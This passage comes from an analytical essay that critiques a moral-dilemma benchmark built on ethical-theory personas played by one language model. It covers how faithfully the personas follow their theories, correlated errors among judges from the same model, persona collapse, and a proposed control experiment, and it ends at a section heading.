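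The Kantian prompt is harder to defend, because it bars both consequences and character as primary reasons. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with scoring criteria by moral philosophers, defines Kant's theory more fully, including duties to develop one's own talents and moral character and to promote other people's happiness. A careful Kantian could obey the OMIT prompt by explaining that the duty comes first and that happiness or character is what the duty is about. A small model that has to give its verdict before its reasons may well leave out both happiness and character.

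The injured deer case shows how this could limit a persona's reasoning. The rule against treating rational agents merely as means does not protect a deer, because a deer is not a rational agent. Kant himself objected to cruelty to animals because it dulls the sympathy we need in dealing with people, and so breaches a duty to oneself. That is largely an argument about character. A persona that avoids discussing character can still test whether everyone could put down badly injured animals, but the answer is obviously yes, and the persona has few other grounds for a judgment.

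The Aristotelian prompt bars "relational ties" as primary reasons, although Aristotle devotes two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship and thinks it worse to cheat a companion than a stranger. He also discusses whether to repay a debt or help a friend first, and says one should generally repay the debt unless helping the friend is much nobler or more urgent. In the case of the debt to your relative, the ban discourages the persona from using this passage, which is one of the most relevant Aristotle wrote.

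Checking whether a persona uses its theory's vocabulary would not show whether it reasons by that theory. When the eight models in the main OMIT experiment reasoned step by step, Lee and colleagues searched the reasoning for named moral theories and principles of medical ethics. They looked at 517 cases in which a model had originally answered no in both frames (N,N). The models named a theory or principle most often in the cases that changed to intervening in both frames (Y,Y), at 44 percent, compared with 38 percent of the cases that became frame-consistent and 30 percent of those that stayed (N,N).

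A better check is to change the facts that a theory treats as basic and see whether the verdict changes as the theory predicts. Suppose a researcher rewrote the debt dilemma several times, making the relative richer and your need greater each time. A utilitarian persona should at some point switch to keeping the money. A Kantian persona might change its verdict if the new facts changed the maxim, but not simply because the total benefit had grown. Lee and colleagues gave the panel only one version of each dilemma, so its verdicts cannot show whether the personas respond to the facts that matter to their theories.

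### Scanlon's complaints, one at a time

The contractualist prompt departs furthest from its source theory. Lee and colleagues have the persona reason "jointly" about everyone affected and choose the option that is "least reasonably rejectable overall". Scanlon compares people's objections one by one, but a persona making an overall judgment could easily add them up instead.

An example from *What We Owe to Each Other* shows the difference. Some equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones, a technician, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Write *c*ᵢ(*P*) for the strength of person *i*'s objection to principle *P*, and suppose that Jones's objection to waiting is 100 and each viewer's objection to the interruption is 1. Put simply, Scanlon looks for the principle whose strongest single objection is weakest:

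choose *P* to minimise maxᵢ *c*ᵢ(*P*).

The strongest objection to waiting has a weight of 100 and the strongest objection to interrupting the match has a weight of 1, so Jones should be freed within minutes however many people are watching. Adding up the objections would mean minimising Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*P*) instead, which would leave Jones where he is once there were more than 100 viewers.

The two methods can also differ when an employer is spraying banned pesticides over a whole district. The prompt bars direct appeals to aggregate utility, which should discourage adding, but the word "overall" encourages it. If the contractualist persona did add, it would often have agreed with the utilitarian. The utilitarian conflicted with the contractualist less often than with any other persona. Adding could explain this, but so could the contractualist often changing its preferred outcome between frames.

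Scanlon's test also applies to principles, whereas the OMIT persona considers which action it could justify to those affected. A principle about when debtors may default affects more people than you and your relative, including future borrowers who would find it harder to get a loan. Chiu and colleagues' definition of contractualism gets both points right. It requires the model to check whether each person could accept the principle behind an act, and to weigh the strongest individual complaints without adding them up.

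The prompt also includes a warning not to retreat to "Williams-style" permissions. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that morality should not make people abandon the projects that give their lives meaning. Scanlon leaves room for something similar, since people can reasonably reject a principle that would burden them too heavily. Lee and colleagues rule out such permissions only as a default, which is defensible, but they give the warning only to this persona. Adding it to all five prompts and running the panel again would show how many labels depend on it.

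### When answering no twice is consistent

The OMIT filter treats every (N,N) pair as inconsistent, but a deontologist who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it can give that pair of answers on principle.

Suppose that a trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the action frame, a colleague at the lever is waiting for your word. In the omission frame, your colleague has decided to pull the lever and you can prevent it. A deontologist might reason as follows:

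1. You must not kill an innocent person, or have someone else do it for you, even to save more people.
2. You also have a duty to prevent other people from killing, but it is weaker and has exceptions.
3. In the action frame, you must therefore answer no.
4. In the omission frame, stopping your colleague would leave five people to die. You may therefore answer no here too.

The result is (N,N), although the deontologist has no general preference for doing nothing.

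Some theories permit an act without requiring it, which is a problem for the filter. Let *A* be the set of answers that a theory permits in the action frame and *O* the set it permits in the omission frame. The filter works as intended if *A* = {Y} and *O* = {N}, or the reverse, because the theory then allows only one response pair. For the deontologist above, *A* = {N} and *O* = {Y, N}, so (N,Y) and (N,N) are both faithful to the theory. The panel model's general tendency to answer "no" could easily determine which pair the persona gives.

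A Kantian persona gets a conflict label only when its answers look like those of someone who ranks the two outcomes and picks the better one. Whether ranking outcomes is enough is one of the main disagreements between deontologists and utilitarians, and the filter removes the answers that show this disagreement most clearly.

The objection is much weaker when you started the act yourself. If you scheduled a bank transfer or queued an email, letting it go through completes your own act, so you cannot defend it as something you merely allowed. The rewriting instructions for OMIT permit several arrangements, and the deontologist's defence is stronger in some than in others.

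| Who set the act in motion | Can a deontologist defend (N,N)? |
|---|---|
| You | Rarely, because you would be completing your own act |
| Your deputy | Rarely, because you answer for what your deputy does on your authority |
| Your predecessor in the job | Sometimes, depending on whether the job makes the decision yours |
| A friend or colleague | Often, if they are acting on their own judgment |
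| A committee or automatic process | Often, if it has the authority to decide |

The defence in any row can fail if someone has a special responsibility. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but would advise against arranging the same operation for the same patient. A doctor is responsible for the patient either way, so it is hard to see how the distinction between doing and allowing could justify the different advice.

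The objection overstates what Lee and colleagues claim. They write that OBR measures a preference for inaction and does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. The dispute is over their further assumption that a persona applying its theory consistently would never give an (N,N) pair.

The published prompts allow a partial test, because they show who initiated each act. If the tested models answer (N,N) just as often when "you" scheduled the act as when a friend is about to do it, the distinction between doing and allowing cannot explain much of their OBR. If they answer (N,N) far less often when "you" scheduled it, some of what OMIT counts as bias may be a moral view that many philosophers hold.

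### Scoring models against philosophers' criteria

The best direct evidence on whether models can reason by a named theory comes from MoReBench-Theory, a part of MoReBench with 150 cases, 30 for each of five theories. Four of these theories are also on the OMIT panel. For the fifth, Chiu and colleagues chose David Gauthier's contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are those that self-interested bargainers would agree to. The test therefore doesn't cover OMIT's care ethics persona.

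Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the criteria for the whole benchmark. For each theory case, an expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning under that theory should include or avoid, gave each a weight from −3 to +3, and passed the list to a second expert for review. The tested models received a definition of the theory and had to give their reasoning and a decision. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then judged which criteria each response met. A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one scores 100.

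Chiu and colleagues scored both the final answer and the thinking trace, which is the text a reasoning model produces before it answers. The table gives the average and range across 14 models.

| Theory | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 (44.6–75.4) | 77.4 (70.4–81.3) |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3–79.0) | 76.0 (66.4–81.8) |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 (41.3–72.0) | 73.1 (62.9–79.4) |
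| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9–74.7) | 73.5 (63.6–78.5) |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3–72.2) | 68.8 (55.0–78.3) |

Chiu and colleagues focus on the models' reasoning traces. The models did best on Kant's and Bentham's theories, while their performance on virtue ethics and contractarianism varied widely. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the training data may have covered Kant and Bentham more, or that common training methods favour their theories.

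The variation in trace scores between models is less impressive than it looks. Three Gemini models have the lowest trace scores for every theory, but Chiu and colleagues generally had only summaries of the traces for closed models like these. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for virtue ethics on its trace but 74.6 on its final answer. The gap between the best and worst models on virtue ethics is 47 points in the traces but 15 in the final answers, where it is about the same as for utilitarianism. Only contractarianism still stands out in the final answers, with a gap of 23 points.

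Most of the criteria concern what the reasoning should cover, so a score of 77 does not mean that a model got 77 percent of the cases right. Chiu and colleagues also had experts write their own arguments for 30 of the general MoReBench cases, which do not assign a theory. The experts' best efforts, at about 500 words each, averaged 53 out of 100 in one group and 55 in another. By the same scoring, the models' final answers averaged 72 on the general cases. The models wrote considerably more and so had more chances to meet a criterion, but this comparison gives no reason to think that they reason worse than philosophers.

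In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue more systematically that the criteria are too strict. They examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases in the general set. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. But one criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring your therapist's advice, which plenty of good answers would leave out. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite such criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They replaced 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

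Some of that rise is to be expected, since more general criteria are usually easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new criteria may be too lenient to separate a strong model from a weak one. Zhu and Lazar also did not rewrite the 150 theory cases, where a different standard for what is too specific applies. Requiring a response to mention universal law would be unfair in a general case but reasonable in a test of Kantian reasoning. Their results are a good reason to distrust the exact theory scores, but they do not show what the correct scores would be.

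Even generous scores would be weak evidence about the OMIT panel. The models in MoReBench-Theory had a paragraph-long definition of each theory and wrote final answers averaging about 5,800 characters. GPT-4.1-mini, which was not among them, had a much shorter definition, gave its verdict first, and then wrote one or two sentences. The evidence suggests that many models can identify what a Kantian would consider, but it doesn't show whether a small model bases its answer on those considerations when it has to start with "yes" or "no".

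### Contradictions that depend on the coding

A model can describe a theory accurately and still apply it differently each time. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, for this inconsistency. They wrote four scenarios and gave each one nine endings, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, for a total of 36 prompts. Each prompt closed with the question "Is this morally correct?" Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and Nokhiz and colleagues then compared every pair of answers to the same scenario in the same style.

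They report that 25 percent of the deontological pairs and 22 percent of the utilitarian pairs conflicted. The deontological figure is 9 pairs out of 36, and 7 of the 9 come from one scenario, in which you tell your mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. The utilitarian figure seems to be a mistake, because the separate results for each model and scenario add up to 7 pairs out of 36, or 19 percent.

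The conflicts themselves are doubtful, judging by the examples that Nokhiz and colleagues work through. One deontological prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule before the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The prompts therefore ask about opposite acts and stress opposite considerations. Llama's two answers are much alike, since both call the matter complex and say that it depends on the circumstances. In simplified form, Nokhiz and colleagues translate them as:

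- *M* ↔ *B*: the choice is morally correct if and only if the decision rests on motives and consequences.
- *M* ↔ *W*: the choice is morally correct if and only if there is an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and to consider long-term effects.

They infer that *B* and *W* must be equivalent, note that the two have different meanings, and count this as a conflict. But two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and these are both true whenever *M*, *B* and *W* are all true. The inference is also unsafe, because *M* stands for the correctness of lying in one answer and of telling the truth in the other.

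The utilitarian example concerns a library budget. In one answer, Llama calls funding small rural branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which Nokhiz and colleagues translate as an obligation to fund them. In the other, it allows that funding the busy branches might be justifiable on utilitarian grounds, but prefers an approach that meets the needs of every branch. An obligation to do one thing rules out permission to do the opposite, but "justifiable" normally means permissible, and two incompatible options can both be permissible. Llama also leaned towards equal access in both answers.

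These examples show that the rates depend heavily on the translation, though not that every conflict in the study is mistaken. A philosopher who read the original answers might count far fewer conflicts. The study also does not test personas, because none of the prompts names a theory or instructs the model to follow one. Still, asking about the same case in several ways would be worth trying on a panel. If a Kantian persona approved of the comforting lie when the prompt mentioned kindness but condemned it when the prompt mentioned truth, it would not be applying a stable theory.

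### Looking inside the model, and changing its training

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, two kinds of question about the same moral scenarios. One cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked whether it was acceptable given its effects on those involved. Shi then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the kind of question from the activations alone.

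The probe for the kind of question was almost unrelated to a second probe that tracked whether the action was acceptable. Shi could also change the models' judgments by slightly shifting their activations along the direction that separated rule questions from consequence questions, so the distinction has some influence on what these models answer.

The distinction may be shallow, though. The probe was right on all of the original test questions, but on only 19 of 32 newly worded ones (59 percent), when guessing would average 16. A simple search for telltale words got 24 right. Shi concludes that such a model has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin make the same point about ETHICS, that a question can mention a rule without being about Kant.

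Training can tie a model to a theory more firmly than a prompt does. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B they had trained only to be helpful. They wrote four constitutions, or sets of guiding principles: one consequentialist, one deontological, one based on virtue ethics, and one for an AI that serves human authority. A larger model used each constitution to revise answers to harmful requests, such as a question about whether to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. Del Pinal and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

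The resulting models took on the expected outlooks, even when all the harmful requests were of one kind, such as harassment. The consequentialist model trained in this narrow way agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones. This is striking because answers to requests about harassment contain little explicit moral philosophy. Del Pinal and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that a little further training is enough to bring one out.

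However, they measured the outlooks by asking whether the model would make a given statement. One statement is that you have a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. Agreeing with that is much easier than following it. A model fine-tuned as a deontologist might still state a rule and then decide by the consequences, as some models did in Ding and colleagues' trolley experiment, and a questionnaire about beliefs would not reveal it.

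### Blind grading by specialists

Specialists in each theory could settle the question most directly by grading the personas' answers without knowing their source. Two specialists per theory and 60 OMIT dilemmas would be enough for a useful first study. The sample should include dilemmas that the filter rejected, since any principled (N,N) pairs that ruled out a label are likely to be among them.

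The specialists should judge each frame themselves before they see any persona's answer. They would mark both "yes" and "no" as required, permitted or forbidden by their theory. This deals with the problem of doing and allowing, because a persona that answers (N,N) gets full credit if its theory permits both answers. It would also show how often the specialists disagree. If two Kantians give opposite verdicts on a third of the dilemmas, no persona can represent "the" Kantian answer to those dilemmas, and the conflict labels for them should be removed.

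The specialists would then grade the personas' verdicts and short justifications, mixed with other answers in the same format, some of which should come from human specialists. The most useful comparison would be with imitations, made by asking GPT-4.1-mini each question without a persona and then having it defend its verdict in Kantian terms. If the specialists rated these imitations as highly as the Kantian persona's answers, the persona prompt would be adding little more than vocabulary.

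The work is manageable. Each specialist would grade 120 persona answers, from sixty dilemmas in two frames, and 120 comparison answers. At two minutes each, that takes eight hours, in addition to the time for the initial judgments. Chiu and colleagues had pairs of experts grade the same answers and report a high κ of 0.75. However, they also report a macro-F1 score of 74.9 for one expert against another, which would normally go with a κ nearer 0.5, so it would be wise to plan for a third specialist to settle disputes.

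The personas would need to follow their theories very accurately for the labels to be reliable. Each conflict label depends on four answers, two from each persona. If each answer had a 90 percent chance of being consistent with its theory, and the errors were independent, all four would be acceptable only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so about a third of the labels would depend on at least one answer that a specialist would reject.

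## Do five personas from one model give five independent views?

The 66 percent estimate assumes that personas make mistakes independently. On a panel like OMIT's they probably don't, because GPT-4.1-mini generates all five personas. Any misreading or default leaning in that model can affect every persona at once. Lee and colleagues need disagreements that come from the theories, and using one model for the whole panel can hide those disagreements and produce spurious ones.

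### False unanimity and false conflict

Suppose competent adherents of the five theories would split three to two over the debt to your relative, with only the utilitarian and the care ethicist in favour of keeping the money. Suppose also that each persona has a 10 percent chance of misreading the story and thinking you are the rich one, which would lead it to favour repayment. If the misreadings are independent, the utilitarian and the care ethicist both make the mistake 1 percent of the time. If the roles always share the same misreading because one model plays them all, both make it 10 percent of the time, and the panel looks unanimous ten times as often on a dilemma that divides the theories.

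Random variation in the answers has the opposite effect. If all five personas favour repayment but each answer has some chance of flipping, one persona's answers may flip in both frames. That persona will look like a consistent opponent of repayment, and the dilemma will get a conflict label.

How often this happens depends heavily on the flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum. When they asked the same question three times, each model's verdicts varied on 4 to 13 percent of the disputes. Trivial edits to the story flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt flipped about 23 percent. If each answer flips independently 7.5 percent of the time, a unanimous panel gets a false conflict on about 3 percent of dilemmas, compared with nearly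 a quarter if the flip rate is 23 percent.

These rates come from older models choosing among five verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to OMIT. Verdicts also flipped most on ambiguous disputes, which are the kind a panel is meant to find. Such flips could still happen at temperature 0, because incidental differences in wording among the five persona prompts could change an answer.

OMIT's total number of labels cannot rule out wavering. Its ten pairs of personas could conflict 6,570 times across 657 dilemmas, and they did so 756 times, or 11.5 percent. Five personas that answered by tossing coins would conflict 12.5 percent of the time. The pattern of the labels is better evidence that the prompts had a systematic effect. Coin tosses would result in about 82 labels for each pair of theories, but utilitarianism and deontology have 166, and virtue ethics and contractualism have 12. Coin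 tosses would also result in about three unanimous dilemmas, while OMIT's panel produced 256.

### What a vote from the same model is worth

Researchers have measured shared errors most carefully on panels of models that judge questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

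*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

Judges from the same model family share more errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, five judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. Using different companies' models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

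The formula does not directly apply to an ethical-theory panel. Kohli's judges all answered the same question, but a Kantian and a utilitarian who disagree may both be applying their theories correctly. The formula applies better to mistakes personas can share, such as misreading who is rich.

### Default leanings

When a persona's prompt gives little guidance on a dilemma, the panel model's usual leanings may decide the answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models from different companies and had each model label the ethical framework behind its own answer, choosing from OMIT's five theories and "other". Utilitarian and deontological labels together made up at least 75 percent of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of utilitarian labels, at about 59 percent, and GPT-5.5 had the highest share of deontological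 labels, at 41 to 45 percent.

A self-chosen label is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. Switching on the models' reasoning mode changed the label on 9 to 19 percent of scenarios but the verdict on only 1 to 9 percent. Madur also wrote the scenarios, and 15 of them are trolley problems and similar cases, which lend themselves to those two labels. Still, if models describe so few of their answers in terms of virtue, care or contracts, personas for those theories may have to depart further from how the panel model usually answers.

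Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a questionnaire that rates the importance of five moral concerns from 0 to 5. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 Mini, the model that OMIT used, averaged 4.5 for harm and 4.7 for fairness, but 2.6 for loyalty, 2.3 for authority and 1.4 for purity. The averages across all 15 models were similar, with high scores for harm and fairness and the lowest for purity, so moving the panel to another company's model would probably not remove this emphasis on harm and fairness.

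### Persona collapse

Persona collapse is the loss of expected differences when one model plays many personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play them. In character, the models filled in a 44-question personality test, rated the 131 relationship disputes from Liu and colleagues, and wrote self-introductions.

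For the personality test, Xiao and colleagues compared the personas with 2,058 people in the United States. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured three properties:

- Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona close to them.
- Uniformity describes how evenly the points are spread. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
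- Complexity estimates how many independent directions neighbouring points vary in.

They also calculated how many of the five answer options a population effectively uses. This number is 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of personas that picks each option. It equals 1 when all the personas give the same answer and 5 when all the options are equally popular.

| | People | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | CoSER-Llama-8B | MiniMax-M2-Her |
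|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Uniformity | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 14.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 22.3 |
| Options used, personality test | 3.69 | 2.98 | 3.23 | 1.36 | 4.49 |
| Options used, moral disputes | not measured | 1.20 | 1.83 | 4.27 | 2.86 |

No model resembled the human sample on all three properties. MiniMax-M2-Her's responses varied widely, but mostly in ways that few people's do. Adding personas hardly helped, and a model's result on one task did not predict its result on another. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality test, yet all its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 moral disputes.

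Xiao and colleagues also examined post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to play literary characters, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, cut coverage on the personality test from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B cut coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, then raised complexity from 4.6 to 6.8 but cut coverage further, to 0.38.

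They conclude that training a model on personas narrows the population it can simulate, but their results on moral disputes complicate this. The same fine-tuning raised the number of options used from 2.99 to 4.27 for Llama and from 1.83 to 1.95 for Qwen, and reinforcement learning raised it to 3.21. The extra variety may be noise, because a persona's political ideology, for instance, explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's moral ratings.

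The evidence applies to OMIT only indirectly. Most of the eight models are small, and a hobby or a home country gives much less guidance on a dilemma than Bentham's principle does, so a panel of ethical theories should collapse into a single view less. If it did collapse, the result would look like agreement, so the 39 percent of dilemmas on which OMIT's panel was unanimous could include both real agreement and collapse.

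### Over-determination

A persona can also determine a model's answers too strongly. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes covering the participant's country, circumstances and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the participant had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Suchecki and Florès measured how well the 31 attributes predicted the models' answers and how well they predicted the participants' answers.

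| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers' own variance that the persona explains | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Variance the persona explains (total human variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained (same scale) | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Effective dimensions across the 15 questions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The models' answers vary less overall than people's do, which can inflate a percentage, so the second row uses a common scale. Even on that scale, the persona accounts for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Repeating the question does not make up for the missing individual differences, because the variation between GPT-5-mini's runs was only 12 percent of the variation in people's answers that their profiles left unexplained.

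A model that answers from a few cues and applies them rigidly would show both over-determination and persona collapse, although the two sound like opposites. Suppose 1,000 personas differ in age, job, home town and respect for rules, but the model uses only respect for rules to decide about the debt. Every persona who respects rules repays, and all the others keep the money. This is collapse because age, job and town no longer affect the answer, and it is over-determination because respect for rules settles every case. Among real people, perhaps 70 percent of those who respect rules would repay, compared with 50 percent of the others.

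Xiao and colleagues found signs of both clustering and exaggerated differences in the same models. Qwen3-32B's personas were more clustered than people are, but those assigned a high level of a personality trait scored 13.7 standard deviations above those assigned a low level, far more than the two standard deviations psychologists would call huge.

This rigidity is a much bigger problem when a panel represents people than when it is used to probe theories. In a panel that probes theories, Bentham's principle is supposed to determine the utilitarian persona's answer, so a designer has little reason to want the variety found among real utilitarians. In a simulated public, that variety is most of what a researcher is trying to measure. Even the consequentialists in the PhilPapers Survey disagreed about the footbridge case, and a single utilitarian persona would replace their differing answers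 with one.

A theory probe is still less reliable if the persona prompt changes more than the theory. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute of a simulated user can shift choices the researcher meant to leave alone. For example, the word "Kantian" might lead the model to play a stern, law-abiding character, who would disagree with a utilitarian about many rule-breaking dilemmas without considering whether a maxim could be a universal law.

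### A control experiment

Lee and colleagues' comparisons with other ways of selecting dilemmas do not show how much the same panel model would have disagreed with itself under other prompts. A researcher could find out by giving the same dilemmas, in both frames, to several kinds of panel.

| Panel | Its five members | Source of disagreement it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The five OMIT personas | Theory, plus the three sources below |
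| Repeats | One neutral prompt without a persona, run five times | Chance |
| Paraphrases | Five rewordings of the neutral prompt | Sensitivity to wording |
| Irrelevant personas | Five characters whose traits have no bearing on the dilemma | Playing any role at all |
| Theory on other models | The five OMIT personas on each of four further models | Quirks of the panel model |

Every panel should run at the same temperature, which should be above zero because repeats at zero would be almost identical by design. The irrelevant personas need the most thought. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that attributes irrelevant to a task should not affect a model's performance, and gives the example of a persona named Gustavo solving maths problems. In a moral dilemma, however, even a name may suggest a culture, so left-handedness or a taste for tea would be safer. The prompts for these personas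 should be as long as OMIT's and contain similar bans, such as an instruction not to give colours as primary reasons.

Let a panel's conflict rate, *C*, be the share of its possible conflict labels that it actually produces. The excess disagreement due to theory is then

*X* = *C*(theory) − max{*C*(repeats), *C*(paraphrases), *C*(irrelevant personas)}.

With 200 dilemmas and ten pairs of members, each panel has 2,000 possible labels. Here are some invented results:

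| Panel | Labels | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 240 | 12% |
| Repeats | 20 | 1% |
| Paraphrases | 60 | 3% |
| Irrelevant personas | 80 | 4% |

The excess is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points, or 160 of the 240 labels. Five irrelevant personas, such as tea drinkers and left-handers, therefore produced about a third as many conflicts as the theory panel. If their conflict rate had been 11 percent, the excess would have been one point, and naming the theories would have made very little difference. A researcher who had run only the repeats would have missed this, because their 1 percent conflict rate suggests that nearly all of the theory panel's conflicts came from the theories.

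The runs on other models test whether the excess is specific to one panel model. Suppose that 60 percent of the 240 conflicts recur on a second model, with the same persona on the same side, while only 10 percent of the conflicts between irrelevant personas do. The theory prompts would then be having a similar effect on both models. That effect might reflect Kant's theory or a caricature of it that both models learned from similar text, so specialists would still have to read the answers.

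The margin of error should be calculated from the number of dilemmas, not the number of labels, because labels on the same dilemma are not independent. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a panel of judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 questions. Treating the votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance cutoff of 1.96, but counting each question once gave 1.52.

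At OMIT's prices, running the theory panel and the three baselines ten times each on all 657 dilemmas would cost about $120.

### Studies that have run part of it

Costa and colleagues had each model answer their questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1. For GPT-4.1 Mini, ratings varied by about 0.09 points between repeats of the same persona and by 0.83 points between personas, roughly nine times as much. Random variation between runs would therefore probably explain little of the disagreement on OMIT's panel. But the 100 personas were general characters, and the experiment didn't include paraphrases or irrelevant personas, so we can't tell how much of the variation any change of prompt would have caused.

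*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026), a study outside ethics, had one small model rate photographs of urban scenes from negative to positive, both without a persona and as 50 copies of each of 24 personas. Copies of the same persona mostly agreed, but changing the persona made little difference. Income and personality had modest effects, politics had a negligible one, and gender had no measurable effect. The personas chose the two extreme ratings 78 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the model without a persona and 35 percent for people. The model matched people's ratings at least as well without a persona. If theory prompts also make answers more extreme, some conflict labels may reflect stronger answers rather than a better grasp of the theories.

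Ding and colleagues' test of theory prompts and a prompt with no outlook on 14 models comes closest to the last row of the design. But their averages for each framing do not show whether the same dilemmas divided the same theories on every model. Madur's results give some reason to doubt that they would. Madur's five models agreed closely overall, but on the 21 scenarios where at least one model gave a different answer, their agreement was no better than chance. Selecting scenarios for disagreement guarantees low agreement, but it does not guarantee a level as low as chance. A persona panel also selects dilemmas for disagreement, so its conflict labels may depend heavily on which model plays the personas.

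## Do panels split on the questions that divide people?

Even if several companies' models reproduced OMIT's conflict labels, the labels might be unrelated to the questions that divide people. Lee and colleagues collected no human judgments, so OMIT can't be used to check this. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given the same dilemmas to a panel of ethical-theory personas and a group of people and compared which dilemmas split each group. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from models without personas, from personas built on age or politics, and in several cases from tasks that are not moral dilemmas.

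### What a three-to-two split can hide

Entropy measures how evenly a set of answers divides. If a share *p* of a group answers yes, the entropy of the group's answers is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. A panel that divides three to two has an entropy of 0.97, the same as a population that divides 60 to 40, so one is easily mistaken for the other.

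Two invented dilemmas show how a panel can split on different questions than the public does. In the first, you find a wallet containing $200 and its wealthy owner's address, and you can return it or give the cash to a food bank. The utilitarian and the care ethicist give the cash away, while the other three personas return the wallet, as 95 percent of people would. In the second, you are worried about your teenage daughter and could read her diary. None of the five personas reads it (the utilitarian because it would damage her trust), but half of the public would.

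| Dilemma | Panel | Panel entropy | People | Human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 3–2 | 0.97 | 95–5 | 0.29 |
| Diary | 5–0 | 0 | 50–50 | 1 |

This panel ranks the two dilemmas in the wrong order, so a researcher who used it to find contested questions would keep the wallet dilemma and discard the diary dilemma.

The main problem is that the panel's members, such as Bentham and Kant, are not a random sample of the public, rather than that the panel is small. Even a random sample of five would seldom be this misleading. Five people drawn at random from a population that divides 95 to 5 would split three to two only about 2 percent of the time, and five drawn from an evenly divided population would all agree about 6 percent of the time.

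### Where models lose track of people

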